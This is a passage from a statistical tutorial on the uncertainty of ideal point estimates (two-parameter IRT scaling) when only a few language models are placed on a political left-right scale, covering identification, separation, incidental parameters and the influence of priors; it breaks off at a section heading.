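# Estimation uncertainty when only a few language models are placed on an ideological scale

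## How language models are placed on an ideological scale

Political scientists use ideal point estimation, a family of statistical methods, to place legislators and judges on a line, usually from left to right, based on their votes. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask several models to respond to a list of political statements or past votes, then estimate each model's position from the pattern of its answers.

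Researchers developed these methods using large tables of data. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, used 1,073 votes by 440 members of the US House of Representatives. A study of language models may have only five or six respondents, which leaves much uncertain that data from a whole legislature would settle.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, use "ideology" to mean a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions and make no claim about underlying beliefs. They attribute the pattern to a model in a given role, such as "voter" or "legislator", because the instructions affect the answers.

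### Six models, 60 items

Take an imaginary study of six language models, A to F, and 60 items, each a statement that a model can only accept or reject. The result is a table of 360 answers, with 1 for agree and 0 for disagree. Four of its rows might look like this:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on high incomes should fall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The state should own the railways | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
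| Police budgets should grow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Citizens should be free to criticise the government | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher wants to use this to give each model a number, which might place E and F to the right of A and B, with C somewhere between. She also wants to know whether the gap between C and D is large or trivial, and how far off each number could be.

Counting right-wing answers gives every item the same weight, including the last row, which gives no information about the models' relative positions. Ready-made questionnaires solve this by fixing the weights in advance. The best known is the Political Compass, which has 62 propositions and two axes. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out its unpublished weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 propositions count towards the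 economic axis and 43 towards the social one. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47, on axes that run from −10 to 10.

Scaling estimates positions on a common line from a table of answers. It also estimates the weights from the same 360 answers, so the researcher does not have to rely on a questionnaire designer's judgement. However, six respondents provide little data for estimating both the weights and the positions.

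### From spatial voting to a formula

The usual statistical model comes from a picture of politics in which policies are points on a line and people prefer the policy nearer to them. The derivation in Clinton and colleagues is short. Let θ be a respondent's position. To agree with an item is to choose a policy at point ζ, and to disagree is to choose one at point ψ. A policy loses appeal with the square of its distance from θ, so the advantage of agreeing is

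(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)θ − (ζ² − ψ²).

The θ² terms cancel and leave a straight line in θ. Nobody votes with perfect consistency, so each option's appeal also gets a random error, and the respondent agrees when the advantage outweighs the error. Dividing by σ, which measures the spread of the error, gives two numbers for each item:

β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ and α = (ζ² − ψ²)/σ.

If the errors follow what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, then

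Pr(agree) = logistic(βθ − α),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. (Normally distributed errors, the main case in Clinton and colleagues, give a curve of almost the same shape.) This is the two-parameter model. Educational testers use it for pupils and exam questions, and their vocabulary has stuck: β is the item's discrimination and α its difficulty. The ratio α/β works out as (ζ + ψ)/2, the midpoint between the two policies, and a respondent who stands exactly there is equally likely to agree or disagree.

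Suppose that agreeing with the item on high incomes corresponds to a policy at 1, disagreeing corresponds to one at −0.5, and σ is 1.5. Then β = 2, α = 0.5 and the midpoint is 0.25. The first row of the next table gives the chance of agreement at three positions, and the other rows change one feature at a time.

| Version of the item | β | α | Midpoint | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
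| As described | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Weaker discrimination | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Midpoint further right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Left agrees, right disagrees | −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

With β = 2, a respondent at 1 is about eleven times as likely to agree as a respondent at −1. With β = 0.5 the ratio is only 1.7, so an answer to that item gives much less information about a respondent's position, and the two-parameter model gives it less weight. A negative β means only that the left supports the item, as with the one about railways. When β is zero, a respondent's position does not affect the probability of agreeing.

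*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formula's two assumptions. The first is that different respondents answer independently of one another. The second is that, once a respondent's position is known, their answer to one item gives no further information about their answer to another. These independence assumptions are harder to accept than the formula's use of distance between policies, since the formula only has to describe a language model's answers, whether or not the model computes anything like that distance.

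### An origin, a unit and a direction

The answers alone do not determine the numerical positions on the scale. Adding 5 to every position and 5β to every α leaves each probability unchanged, as does doubling every position and halving every β, or reversing the sign of both. So the scale has no natural zero, unit or right-hand end. Clinton and colleagues compare the problem to temperature, where a forecast means little until people agree on Fahrenheit or centigrade.

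One remedy is to fix two respondents as anchors. A suggested choice for the US Senate is to put the liberal Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1, which sets the origin, unit and direction of the scale. The choice of anchors also affects how wide the other respondents' intervals look. Alternatively, the researcher can require the positions to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Left and right are then still interchangeable, so she must add a rule that sets the direction, for instance that model F lies above zero or that the item on high incomes has a positive β.

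The rule that sets a scale's direction should rely on a case that clearly belongs on one side. In *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) warn against using a centrist such as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor to set the direction of a scale for the US Supreme Court. A centrist could fall on either side of zero, so the constraint may not distinguish the true scale from its mirror image. Researchers know who the extremists in a legislature are, but they may not know this for six language models, and an item with an obvious political direction can then be the safer choice. Aldahoul and colleagues could use human anchors because they scaled their models together with Supreme Court justices. They used Antonin Scalia for the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg for the liberal end.

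None of these conventions locates the political centre. If the six positions have a mean of zero, zero is the average of those six models, and replacing one of them moves it. The unit is also specific to each study, so a gap of 0.8 in one study may be quite a different distance from a gap of 0.8 in another.

### The vocabulary of uncertainty

Much of the work in this field is Bayesian, which means it uses probabilities to describe unknown quantities. A *prior* is the probability distribution that the researcher gives a parameter before seeing the answers, such as a bell curve around zero for positions. Combining the prior with the answers produces the *posterior* distribution.

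A *posterior interval* is a range that contains a parameter with a stated probability, often 95%, given the answers, the two-parameter model and the prior. The same calculation also supports statements about several respondents at once, such as Clinton and colleagues' example that one Supreme Court justice is more likely than another to be the median.

If a study were repeated many times with the models' true positions held fixed, the *coverage* of its intervals would be the share of repetitions in which they contained those positions. Coverage is therefore a property of the method, not of any single result. A 95% interval that contains the true position only 70% of the time is too narrow. Researchers can't repeat the real study this way, but they can choose true values, simulate many sets of answers from them, and count how often the intervals contain those values.

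A *bootstrap* refits the statistical model to resampled or simulated data to see how much the estimates vary. In *The One-Word Census*, a simple example from outside politics, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers in 96 categories ("Name a tree") and scored how unusual each model's answers were. To get an interval for each score, he resampled the categories with replacement 2,000 times, so each sample repeated some categories and left out others.

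### Three sources of uncertainty

Parikh's intervals show how much a score depends on the choice of categories, but they would not show how much it depends on the other models in the comparison. An interval for an ideological position can also capture only part of the uncertainty, which has at least three sources.

The first is that a model's answers vary when someone repeats or slightly rewords the question. Aldahoul and colleagues found very high agreement between repeated answers when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. When they reworded the instruction, agreement fell to about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In eight models, Debevc and colleagues separated the variation due to the spread of a model's probabilities over the possible answers to a fixed prompt from the variation due to changes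 in the prompt. Lowering the temperature reduced the first but increased the second, and the total stayed roughly flat in the larger models. A single run at temperature zero can therefore make a model's answers look steadier than they are. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Political Compass results for five models in English, Spanish and French, with four runs for each combination. All five stayed on the economic left, but their coordinates shifted with the language, some much more than others.

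The choice of items also adds uncertainty, because another 60 statements on the same subjects might put the models in different places. The results of Aldahoul and colleagues give reason to think so. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative of their models on bills before Congress and among the most liberal on survey questions about policy, while Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction. Some of that reversal may come from the role the models had to play and from the statistical method, since both changed along with the items. Still, repeat runs on the bills alone would not have revealed it.

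The third source of uncertainty is the estimation of β and α for every item, which becomes a serious problem when the researcher has only six respondents. If only E and F accept a tax cut, the item may discriminate sharply between left and right, or the two models may have happened to agree on something that has little to do with ideology. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, measured how the numbers of respondents and items affect error in simulated tests of ability, which use the same formula. The error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, and the error in positions shrank with the square root of the number of items. Simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) also showed that adding items does little to improve estimates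 of the item parameters. However, Takayama and Shimizu's smallest group had 25 respondents, and they fitted the square-root rule only from 100 upwards, so it is a rough guide at best for a study with six.

A fixed-item standard error leaves out this third part. It treats the estimated β and α as exact and measures only the uncertainty that remains in the position. Clinton and colleagues point out that the leading method of their day took this shortcut to save computation, and that its inventors, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, admitted it was invalid. The omitted part could be most of the uncertainty with six language models, though it may be small with hundreds of legislators.

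### Why distinct models are few

More respondents would reduce the uncertainty, but repeated runs of the same model do not supply them. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 105 items. Following a rule of thumb that a sample should have at least five times as many respondents as items, they collected 105 responses per model to each item and reported a sample of 630. The repeats help show how steadily each model answers, but the sample still contains only six models. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated queries may reduce noise but create no new independent respondents. Intervals that treat the 630 as separate respondents will therefore be too narrow.

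The six models were also related. Wachter and colleagues trained a liberal and a conservative version of each of two models, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama. This was a sensible way to get respondents at known ends of the scale, but it left only two lineages. Larger collections also include related models. Parikh's 105 models came from a little over twenty developers, and models from the same family shared specific rare answers more often than their general response patterns would predict. Takayama and Shimizu used public leaderboards with 6,544 entries, many of them adaptations of someone else's model, and caution that this is not a count of independently developed families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture are more likely to make the same mistakes.

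It is hard to say in general how much information is lost when related models give similar answers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judging software packages gave about as much information as 1.6 independent judges. That figure probably overstates the problem, since models should agree on a package that plainly belongs in the category. Likewise, two language models at the same political position should give similar answers, and the two-parameter model allows for that. But when related models agree more than their positions explain, the estimated positions can reflect a habit the family shares rather than ideology.

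Money also limits the number of models, though more because a careful test needs many questions than because each question is expensive. Wachter and colleagues used about 40 hours of graphics-processor time and spent under $10 in fees. To measure how far the prompt moved the result, Debevc and colleagues ran 5,400 configurations of a 62-item test, or 334,800 questions, on each of eight models from two families, Gemma and Qwen.

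## Count what the answers can identify before fitting anything

A scaling program will return six positions and six intervals from almost any table of answers. Before running one, the researcher can calculate how much of that output her 360 answers can support.

### Parameters and answers

In one dimension, N models and J items have N positions, J discriminations and J difficulties. Two conventions fix the origin and the unit of the scale, which leaves

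N + 2J − 2

free parameters. (The choice of direction only picks between two mirror images, so it removes none.) Six models and 60 items therefore have 124 free parameters.

Suppose 36 of the items are unanimous, like the one about criticising the government. The other 24 are split items, on which at least one model differs from the rest. They provide 144 answers for estimating 52 parameters, of which 48 describe the items and only four describe the models, because the two conventions leave only four of the six positions free.

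The number of parameters to estimate varies widely among courts and legislatures. Clinton and colleagues list 435 parameters for nine Supreme Court justices and 213 cases, or 433 after the two restrictions. Lewis and Poole give an example for NOMINATE, the program that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal built to scale the US Congress. With 100 legislators and 500 votes, NOMINATE estimates 1,101 parameters from 50,000 choices.

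| Data | Respondents | Items | Answers | Parameters | Answers per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all items | 6 | 60 | 360 | 124 | 2.9 |
| Six models, split items only | 6 | 24 | 144 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Six models, ten times the items | 6 | 600 | 3,600 | 1,204 | 3.0 |
| Supreme Court, 1994–97 | 9 | 213 | 1,907 | 433 | 4.4 |
| A legislature of 100 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 1,101 | 45 |

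The third row shows that a longer questionnaire barely helps. As J grows, the number of answers per parameter approaches N/2, so with six models it can never exceed three. Matching the legislature's ratio in the last row would take about 90 models.

A second axis, such as the social one on the Political Compass, makes the shortage worse. Each model then has two positions and each item three parameters, and Clinton and colleagues show that the scale needs six restrictions instead of two. That leaves 78 parameters to estimate from the same 144 answers to the 24 split items.

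### Unanimous items and the 31 possible splits

A unanimous item fits every ordering of the models equally well. The program can put the item's midpoint far beyond all six models, or set β to zero and make agreement almost certain for every model, and neither choice depends on the models' order. Clinton and colleagues left unanimous votes out of their analysis of the House. A researcher who leaves out unanimous items should still report how many there were, because setting the standard deviation of the positions to one stretches whatever differences remain. Six models that agree on most of the questionnaire can then look as spread out as six that agree on very little.

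Lopsided items are not much better. In the House data, 66 of the 1,073 votes did not clearly discriminate between left and right, and all but two of those had margins of 60–40 or wider. With six models, a single dissenter makes the margin 83–17, and every split except 3–3 is wider than 60–40.

An agree-or-disagree item can split six models into two groups in 31 ways, ignoring which group agrees (for N models, the number is 2^(N−1) − 1). Six of these splits isolate one model, 15 set two against four, and 10 set three against three. If the models stand in a fixed order and answer without error, an item can only divide them at one of the five gaps between neighbours, so only five of the 31 splits fit any one ordering. Two of those isolate a model at an end, two separate a pair at an end from the other four, and one divides the models into left and right halves.

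In the table of answers from the imaginary study, three items split the models. The item on high incomes separates E and F from the rest. The item on railways separates A, B and D from C, E and F, and the item on police budgets makes the same division with the answers reversed, so the three items give only two distinct splits. Together they place D to the left of C, but they leave A tied with B and E tied with F. A complete ordering needs at least one item that splits the models at each of the five gaps between neighbouring models. Repeated splits still have some value because they make it less likely that the division was an accident.

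She can tally the splits by hand and look for the ordering that fits the most items. If all 31 splits were equally likely, about four of the 24 items would fit any given ordering by chance. But there are 360 possible orderings, counting each ordering and its reverse as one, so the best of them will usually fit noticeably more than four items. She can get a fairer benchmark than four by shuffling each item's answers among the models and repeating the search.

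The tally can also reveal a model that is eccentric rather than ideologically extreme. If one model answers an item differently from all the others, the item fits perfectly only if that model is at an end of the scale. This is true whether the lone answer is left-wing or right-wing, because the program can choose the sign of β for each item. A model that often dissents alone can therefore end up at an extreme even if its unusual answers have no consistent political direction.

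Even perfectly consistent answers can put respondents in order without giving reliable distances between them. *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting* proves that a standard calculation on legislators' rates of agreement recovers their order when they vote without error. In that case, two respondents disagree on exactly the items whose midpoints lie between them. If 14 of the 24 split items fall between C and E and only one falls between D and C, C and E will look far apart. They may really be far apart, or the questionnaire's author may have written many items that divide them.

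Londregan (1999) made a more general version of this objection in *Estimating Legislators' Preferred Points*. He showed that methods that estimate positions and proposals together from votes alone are not identified, because their estimates inherit the coarseness of the votes. The six yes-or-no answers to an item can form only 64 patterns. Given the positions, two items with the same pattern get the same estimated β and α, however different they really are. If C stands at 0.2 and E at 1.0, items with midpoints at 0.3 and 0.9 will often produce the same six answers. With 100 legislators, some would probably stand between those midpoints, and their votes would help tell the items apart. Londregan's remedy was to add a model of how proposals reach the agenda.

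### When an item divides the models perfectly

Maximum likelihood, the most common method of estimation, chooses the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. It fails on items that fit the ordering perfectly.

Suppose the positions are A = −1.3, B = −1.0, D = −0.3, C = 0.2, E = 1.0 and F = 1.4. On the high-incomes item only E and F agree, so put the midpoint at 0.6, halfway between C and E. Under the two-parameter model, each model then gives its observed answer with probability logistic(β × its distance from the midpoint). Multiplying the six probabilities gives the likelihood:

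| β | Probability of all six observed answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.999 |

As β grows, the probability keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it, so no finite β is best. Statisticians call this *separation*. The program either stops at a large β that depends on its settings or reports an error. The curve turns into a step as β grows, with certain disagreement on one side of the midpoint and certain agreement on the other. This is Guttman scaling, an older method that Poole and Rosenthal describe in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* as a degenerate case of their own model.

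Separation does not show that an item discriminates sharply. According to the second row of the table, an item with a true β of 2 would produce these answers about a third of the time. In a legislature, someone usually votes out of ideological order, and one such vote keeps the estimate finite, but six models will often give no such answer.

Estimated positions can also grow without limit. Clinton and Jackman (2009) point out in *To Simulate or NOMINATE* that maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for extremely lopsided votes or for legislators with extreme voting records. If F takes the right-hand side of every split item, the likelihood rises as F moves further right. Fixing the standard deviation at one keeps F's position finite but forces the others closer together until, at the limit, F is at 2.24 and the other five are all at −0.45. Clinton and colleagues had a similar problem when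 they tried to measure party pressure in the Senate, because a perfect party-line vote is consistent with infinite pressure.

Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011) made W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE, available as free software in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*. It avoids infinite positions by confining everyone to the range from −1 to 1. Clinton and Jackman ran it on 99 important Senate votes from 2007. Fifteen of the 101 senators landed exactly on the boundary. Eight of them, including Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, got −1, so the estimates don't rank those eight relative to each other. Senator Debbie Stabenow got −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, on a scale two units long.

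Two of the program's other safeguards don't help a study of six models. By default, it discards votes with less than 2.5% on the losing side, but one dissenter among six models is already 17%. It also limits the gap between respondents on the boundary and their nearest neighbours, but not in bodies with fewer than 20 members. Clinton and Jackman observe that such defaults act partly as a prior. An explicit prior on β deals with separation more openly, although the results then depend on which prior the researcher chose.

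### Why more items do not cure the problem

A researcher who can't find more models can write more items instead. This reduces some of the uncertainty about positions, since each model answers more questions, but it runs into the *incidental parameters problem*, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948.

It arises when a statistical model has some parameters that all the data share and others that belong to only one small part of the data. Here the positions are shared, while each β and α belongs to a single item. The trouble builds up as follows:

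1. A new item brings two new unknowns and six answers.
2. Given the positions, only those six answers bear on the new β and α. Adding a hundred other items leaves the item's own evidence just as thin.
3. The program uses the estimated β as a weight when it estimates positions. The maximum-likelihood position of model i solves Σⱼ βⱼ(yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) = 0, where yᵢⱼ is the model's answer to item j and pᵢⱼ is its estimated probability of agreeing.
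4. The same answers determine both the weight and the position. When an answer happens to match the emerging order, it raises the item's estimated β and so gains influence. When it happens to go against the order, it loses influence.

Because of the last step, errors in the item parameters tend to reinforce whatever order the program has already found, rather than averaging out over a long questionnaire.

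*Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models* (Arellano and Hahn, 2006) illustrates the problem with an example that has an exact answer. Adapted to this setting, the example has six models give each item a numerical score. The scores vary around the item's true average with a variance of 1 for every item, and the researcher wants to estimate that variance. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around each item's estimated average. Because that average is calculated from the same six scores, they lie closer to it than to the true average. As the number of items grows, the estimate therefore approaches 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, instead of 1.

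In repeated studies with 10 items, 95% of the estimates would fall between about 0.54 and 1.19, a range that includes the true value of 1. With 60 items the range is 0.71 to 0.97, and with 600 it is 0.79 to 0.88. Adding items makes the interval more misleading because it narrows around a value below 1.

In this example the researcher can correct the error by dividing by five instead of six. The two-parameter model has no such simple correction, but a simplified version shows how its position estimates can go wrong. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, every item has β = 1, and the true gap between the models is d. Unanimous items drop out. On a split item the best-fitting α lies exactly halfway between the two models, so when A agrees and B does not, the program gives each model's observed answer a probability of logistic(d/2). The estimate of d is therefore the value for which logistic(d/2)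 equals the share of split items where A is the one that agrees. Since the true value of that share is logistic(d), the program estimates twice the real gap, and adding more items does not correct this.

With more models, the exaggeration factor falls to roughly N/(N − 1), which is 1.2 for six models and 1.01 for 100. If the researcher has fixed the standard deviation of the positions, they can't stretch uniformly, and the estimated discriminations are inflated instead. Each answer then looks more informative than it is, which makes fixed-item standard errors even smaller.

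These figures may not carry over exactly when β varies between items. Simulations in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004) showed that the bias in related models varied much more than earlier work had suggested. Still, Arellano and Hahn show that in well-behaved cases the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations behind each incidental parameter, which here is the number of models. Carroll's annotated bibliography, *Ideal Point Estimation* (2023), likewise describes Londregan as showing that standard maximum-likelihood estimates are biased unless there are many individuals as well as many choices.

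Clinton and colleagues respond that Bayesian methods need no large-sample approximation, because the number of parameters is fixed once the data are in and the posterior is a valid summary for any number of respondents. They are right, which is a good reason to prefer Bayesian methods for small studies. But the posterior is valid given the prior, and the prior has a lot of influence when there are only six answers for each pair of item parameters. Peress's simulations of small chambers and the measured effects of adding respondents or items give a better idea of how large the remaining errors are.

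### Repeated queries and related models

Repeated queries would be an easy way to get more than six usable answers per item if the two-parameter model were literally true and every query produced a fresh random error. Asking each language model the same question a thousand times would then reveal its probability of agreeing almost exactly, and 360 known probabilities would be more than enough to solve for 124 parameters.

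Language models also have quirks that persist from one query to the next. A model may be well to the left on most subjects and still favour larger police budgets every time someone asks. One can write this as

log-odds of agreeing = βθ − α + quirk,

where the quirk belongs to one model and one item. Repetition averages out the response noise and leaves the quirk untouched. Even with unlimited queries, estimating β and α would amount to drawing a straight line through six scattered points, whose horizontal positions are themselves estimates. A seventh model would add a point to every line, and more queries only measure the existing six more accurately.

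Counting the repeats as new respondents can greatly narrow the intervals. In the extreme case where a model never changes its answers, ten runs multiply the log-likelihood by ten. The estimates don't change, but their standard errors shrink by a factor of about 3.2, even though the repeats add no information. Wachter and colleagues' 105 responses per item would shrink them about tenfold. It is safer to combine the repeats into one answer or proportion for each model and item, and to use the variation between them only to measure response noise.

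Models from the same family fall between repeated queries and new respondents. If E and F are two versions of one model and always answer alike, the six rows contain five distinct respondents. The number of possible splits then falls from 31 to 15, and the number of gaps that can order the models from five to four. If A and B are also duplicates, only seven splits and three gaps remain. Related models do sometimes disagree, so the loss is usually smaller, and she can roughly estimate it by counting the split items on which each related pair differs.

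Research on political parties suggests how much a habit shared by a family of models can distort their estimated positions. Clinton and colleagues warn that when something pushes all members of a party the same way, the standard scaling model includes that push in their estimated positions and exaggerates the distance between parties. When they scaled the US Senate of 1997–98 in the usual way, every Democrat stood to the left of every Republican. They then allowed for a separate party effect on each of 277 close votes and found a clear effect on 93 of them. With this change the parties overlapped, and John Breaux, the most conservative Democrat, stood at about the same point as the Republicans Arlen Specter and James Jeffords.

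The same correction is hardly practical for six models. Adding one family effect for each split item would raise the number of parameters from 52 to 76, with the same 144 answers. Clinton and colleagues also needed votes they could assume were free of party effects. They used lopsided votes, but it is not obvious which items would be free of a developer's influence. When the budget allows one more model, one from a new developer is therefore usually a better choice than another version of a model already in the table.

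## Choose priors and show how much they decide

A prior keeps β finite even when an item fits the order of the models perfectly, because it makes very large values improbable. But with only six answers per item, the estimate can depend more on the prior than on the answers. We can show this by hand for a single item.

### Six answers and three priors

Suppose the six models' positions are known to be −1.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. The three on the left disagree with an item and the three on the right agree. The researcher gives α and β normal priors with mean zero, sets the standard deviation of β's prior to s, and finds the most probable values of both.

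The difficulty needs no calculation. Exchanging left with right and "agree" with "disagree" leaves the six answers as they were, so the most probable α is zero. Each model then gives its observed answer with probability logistic(β × its distance from zero), and two models stand at each distance. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

2[log logistic(0.25β) + log logistic(0.75β) + log logistic(1.25β)] − β²/(2s²).

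At the peak its slope is zero, which gives

β/s² = 2[0.25/(1 + e^(0.25β)) + 0.75/(1 + e^(0.75β)) + 1.25/(1 + e^(1.25β))].

The left-hand side measures the prior's pull towards zero, and the right-hand side measures how strongly the answers favour a sharper item. With s = 5, for example, both sides are about 0.18 at β = 4.5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a less tidy item, on which the two central models swap answers.

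| Prior standard deviation of β | Most probable β | Chance that the model at 0.25 agrees | Most probable β if the central pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| 31.6 | 14.2 | 0.97 | 2.4 |

The same six answers give a β of 1.1 or 14.2, depending on a number the researcher chose for the prior before seeing them. Many Bayesian programs report the posterior mean instead of the peak, which widens the spread. With α held at zero, the three means are about 1.2, 5.9 and 28.

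A standard deviation of 31.6 is a variance of 1,000, and researchers pick such numbers in order not to influence the result. But under that prior only 5% of items have a β between −2 and 2. On 91% of items with a midpoint at zero, the model at 1.25 would give the same answer at least 99 times out of 100. A prior that is "vague" about β is therefore a strong assumption that items are very sharp. (The narrow prior is an assumption too, since it leaves only a 5% chance of a β beyond 2 in either direction.)

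The choice of prior can reverse the order of two models even when their answers stay the same. Once β and α are fixed, a model's estimated position depends on its answers only through the sum of the β values of the items it agrees with. Suppose two new models, G and H, answer alike except that G alone agrees with one tidy item and H alone agrees with three untidy ones. Under the narrowest prior, these items add 1.1 to G's sum and 2.6 to H's, so H is placed further right. With a prior standard deviation of 5, they add 4.5 and 6.5, and H is still further right. Under the vague prior, they add 14.2 and 7.3, so G is placed further right.

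Readers also need to know the unit of the scale to interpret the prior's standard deviation. If the researcher moves her two anchors from −1 and 1 to −2 and 2, every position doubles, and a β of 1 now describes an item twice as sharp as before. She therefore has to state the anchors along with the prior.

### Separate normal priors for each item

The worked example used the simplest choice, an independent normal prior for each β and each α. This prior lets an item favour either side and uses no information from the other items. The researcher has to supply the standard deviations, and the six answers can do little to correct a bad guess.

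Simulations in *HBMIRT*, which introduces a program for fitting these models in the statistical package SAS, show that wide priors can inflate discriminations even with far more respondents. The simulated tests had 25 items, whose true discriminations averaged 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Two sets of priors for β were centred on the correct average of 1, with standard deviations of 10 and 2. With 50 respondents, both gave estimates that were too high by at least 0.2 on average. The bias was no smaller with 100 respondents and became small only at 500. On the six-answer item, the wider prior would put the most probable β at about 7.8.

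The priors for β and α also interact, because an item's midpoint is α/β. Doubling the standard deviation of α without changing the prior for β puts the typical midpoint twice as far from the center of the scale, so the prior implies many more unanimous items.

Positions also need a prior, usually a normal one with a standard deviation of 1. This prior tends to matter less than the one on β, because each position is estimated from 24 informative answers and each β from six. It mainly pulls a model that sits far from the others closer to them, which is a reason to look closely at any outlier.

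### Positive discrimination only

In educational testing, a pupil who knows more should be more likely to answer any sound question correctly, so testers often restrict β to positive values. They either cut off a normal prior at zero or put a normal prior on log β. If the prior on log β has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of β for the six-answer item is about 3.0, taken at the peak of the posterior for log β.

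Agreeing with a political item can be the left-wing or the right-wing answer, as the railway item shows. A user of the statistical software Stan who was fitting votes on bills noted in the forum discussion *2pl IRT / Ideal Point Identification with brms* that discrimination "is not necessarily positive in this context". A researcher who wants positive values must first recode every item so that agreement is the right-wing answer. That is easy for income tax but much harder for free trade or online speech, where the direction may be part of what she wants to find out.

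A recoding mistake is hard to notice afterwards. Suppose a researcher codes the six-answer item backwards, so that the three left-hand models appear to agree. With an ordinary normal prior, β is −1.1 instead of 1.1, and the item keeps its full weight. With a normal prior cut off at zero, the most probable β is zero, so one of the tidiest items in the questionnaire appears irrelevant to ideology, with no explanation in the output.

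Restricting a few items is a safer way to set the direction of the scale. By default, the *HBMIRT* program keeps one β positive on each dimension and lets the researcher add more. If that β turns out to be near zero, the item fails to set a direction, just as a centrist judge would. Restricting three or four items with an obvious direction makes this less likely.

### Estimating the spread from all the items

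With a hierarchical prior, the data partly determine the standard deviation that the researcher would otherwise choose. The prior treats the items as a sample from a population, and the program estimates that population's average β and α, and the spread around those averages, from all the items together. It then pulls each item's estimates towards the averages, strongly if the items seem alike and weakly if they seem to differ. The researcher chooses priors only for the averages and spreads.

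König, Spoden and Frey (2020) provide the standard test of this approach for small samples in *An Optimized Bayesian Hierarchical Two-Parameter Logistic Model for Small-Sample Item Calibration*. They simulated tests of 25 and 50 items with 50, 75, 100, 150, 200 or 500 respondents, drawing 100 data sets for each condition. In the simulated population, the standard deviation was 0.25 for log β and 1 for the items' midpoints. Their hierarchical prior gave more accurate item parameters than separate priors did at every sample size. With at least 100 respondents, its accuracy was close to that of a study with 500, but errors began to grow below 100. Two popular non-Bayesian methods often failed, and with 50 items they gave no usable results for 50 or 75 respondents.

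The prior on the spread matters too. König and colleagues overestimated how much discriminations varied when they used the inverse gamma distribution, a traditional choice. They preferred a half-Cauchy or an exponential distribution, which both allow a spread close to zero. Both priors caused numerical trouble in samples below 500 until the researchers rewrote the model in terms of independent standardised variables, so the same change is a good first response to warnings of "divergent transitions".

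In *HBMIRT*, with 50 respondents, the hierarchical prior overestimated discriminations by only 0.05, but its intervals were 44% longer than those from a prior that exactly matched the true population. The difference fell to 18% with 100 respondents and 3% with 500.

A prior that pulls items towards an average biases the estimates for unusual items. With 100 respondents and the exactly correct prior, an item whose true β was one unit above average would be estimated about 0.7 too low. School tests contain few such items because test writers remove them. A political questionnaire may mix an item on income tax, which separates left from right sharply, with one on space exploration, which barely does, and the prior makes them look more alike than they are.

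Pulling items towards their average β can also make them all look less political, because that average is near zero if "agree" is the left-wing answer to half the items and the right-wing answer to the other half. To avoid this, the forum user let the average discrimination depend on party. With language models, the researcher can let it depend on the direction she expects of each item. If she misjudges an item, its β can still take the opposite sign, which the positive-only prior would not allow.

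With six models, a hierarchical prior can also run into separation one level up, in the spread of β. If the six positions are again treated as known and α is zero, the tidy item's six answers have a probability, averaged over the prior for β, of 0.21 when the spread is 5 and 0.43 when it is 31.6. Twenty-four such items would favour the larger spread by a factor of tens of millions, and an even larger spread would fit better. Only items that break the order count against a larger spread. The item on which the central pair swaps has probabilities of 0.025 and 0.0055 at the same two spreads, so each such item cancels about two tidy ones. If nearly every split item fits the order, the answers set no upper limit on the spread, and the second layer of priors determines it. König and colleagues caution that the thick tail of the half-Cauchy may be a problem in logistic models, and they describe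 the exponential as more conservative. The exponential is the better default for six models.

### What psychometricians call a small sample

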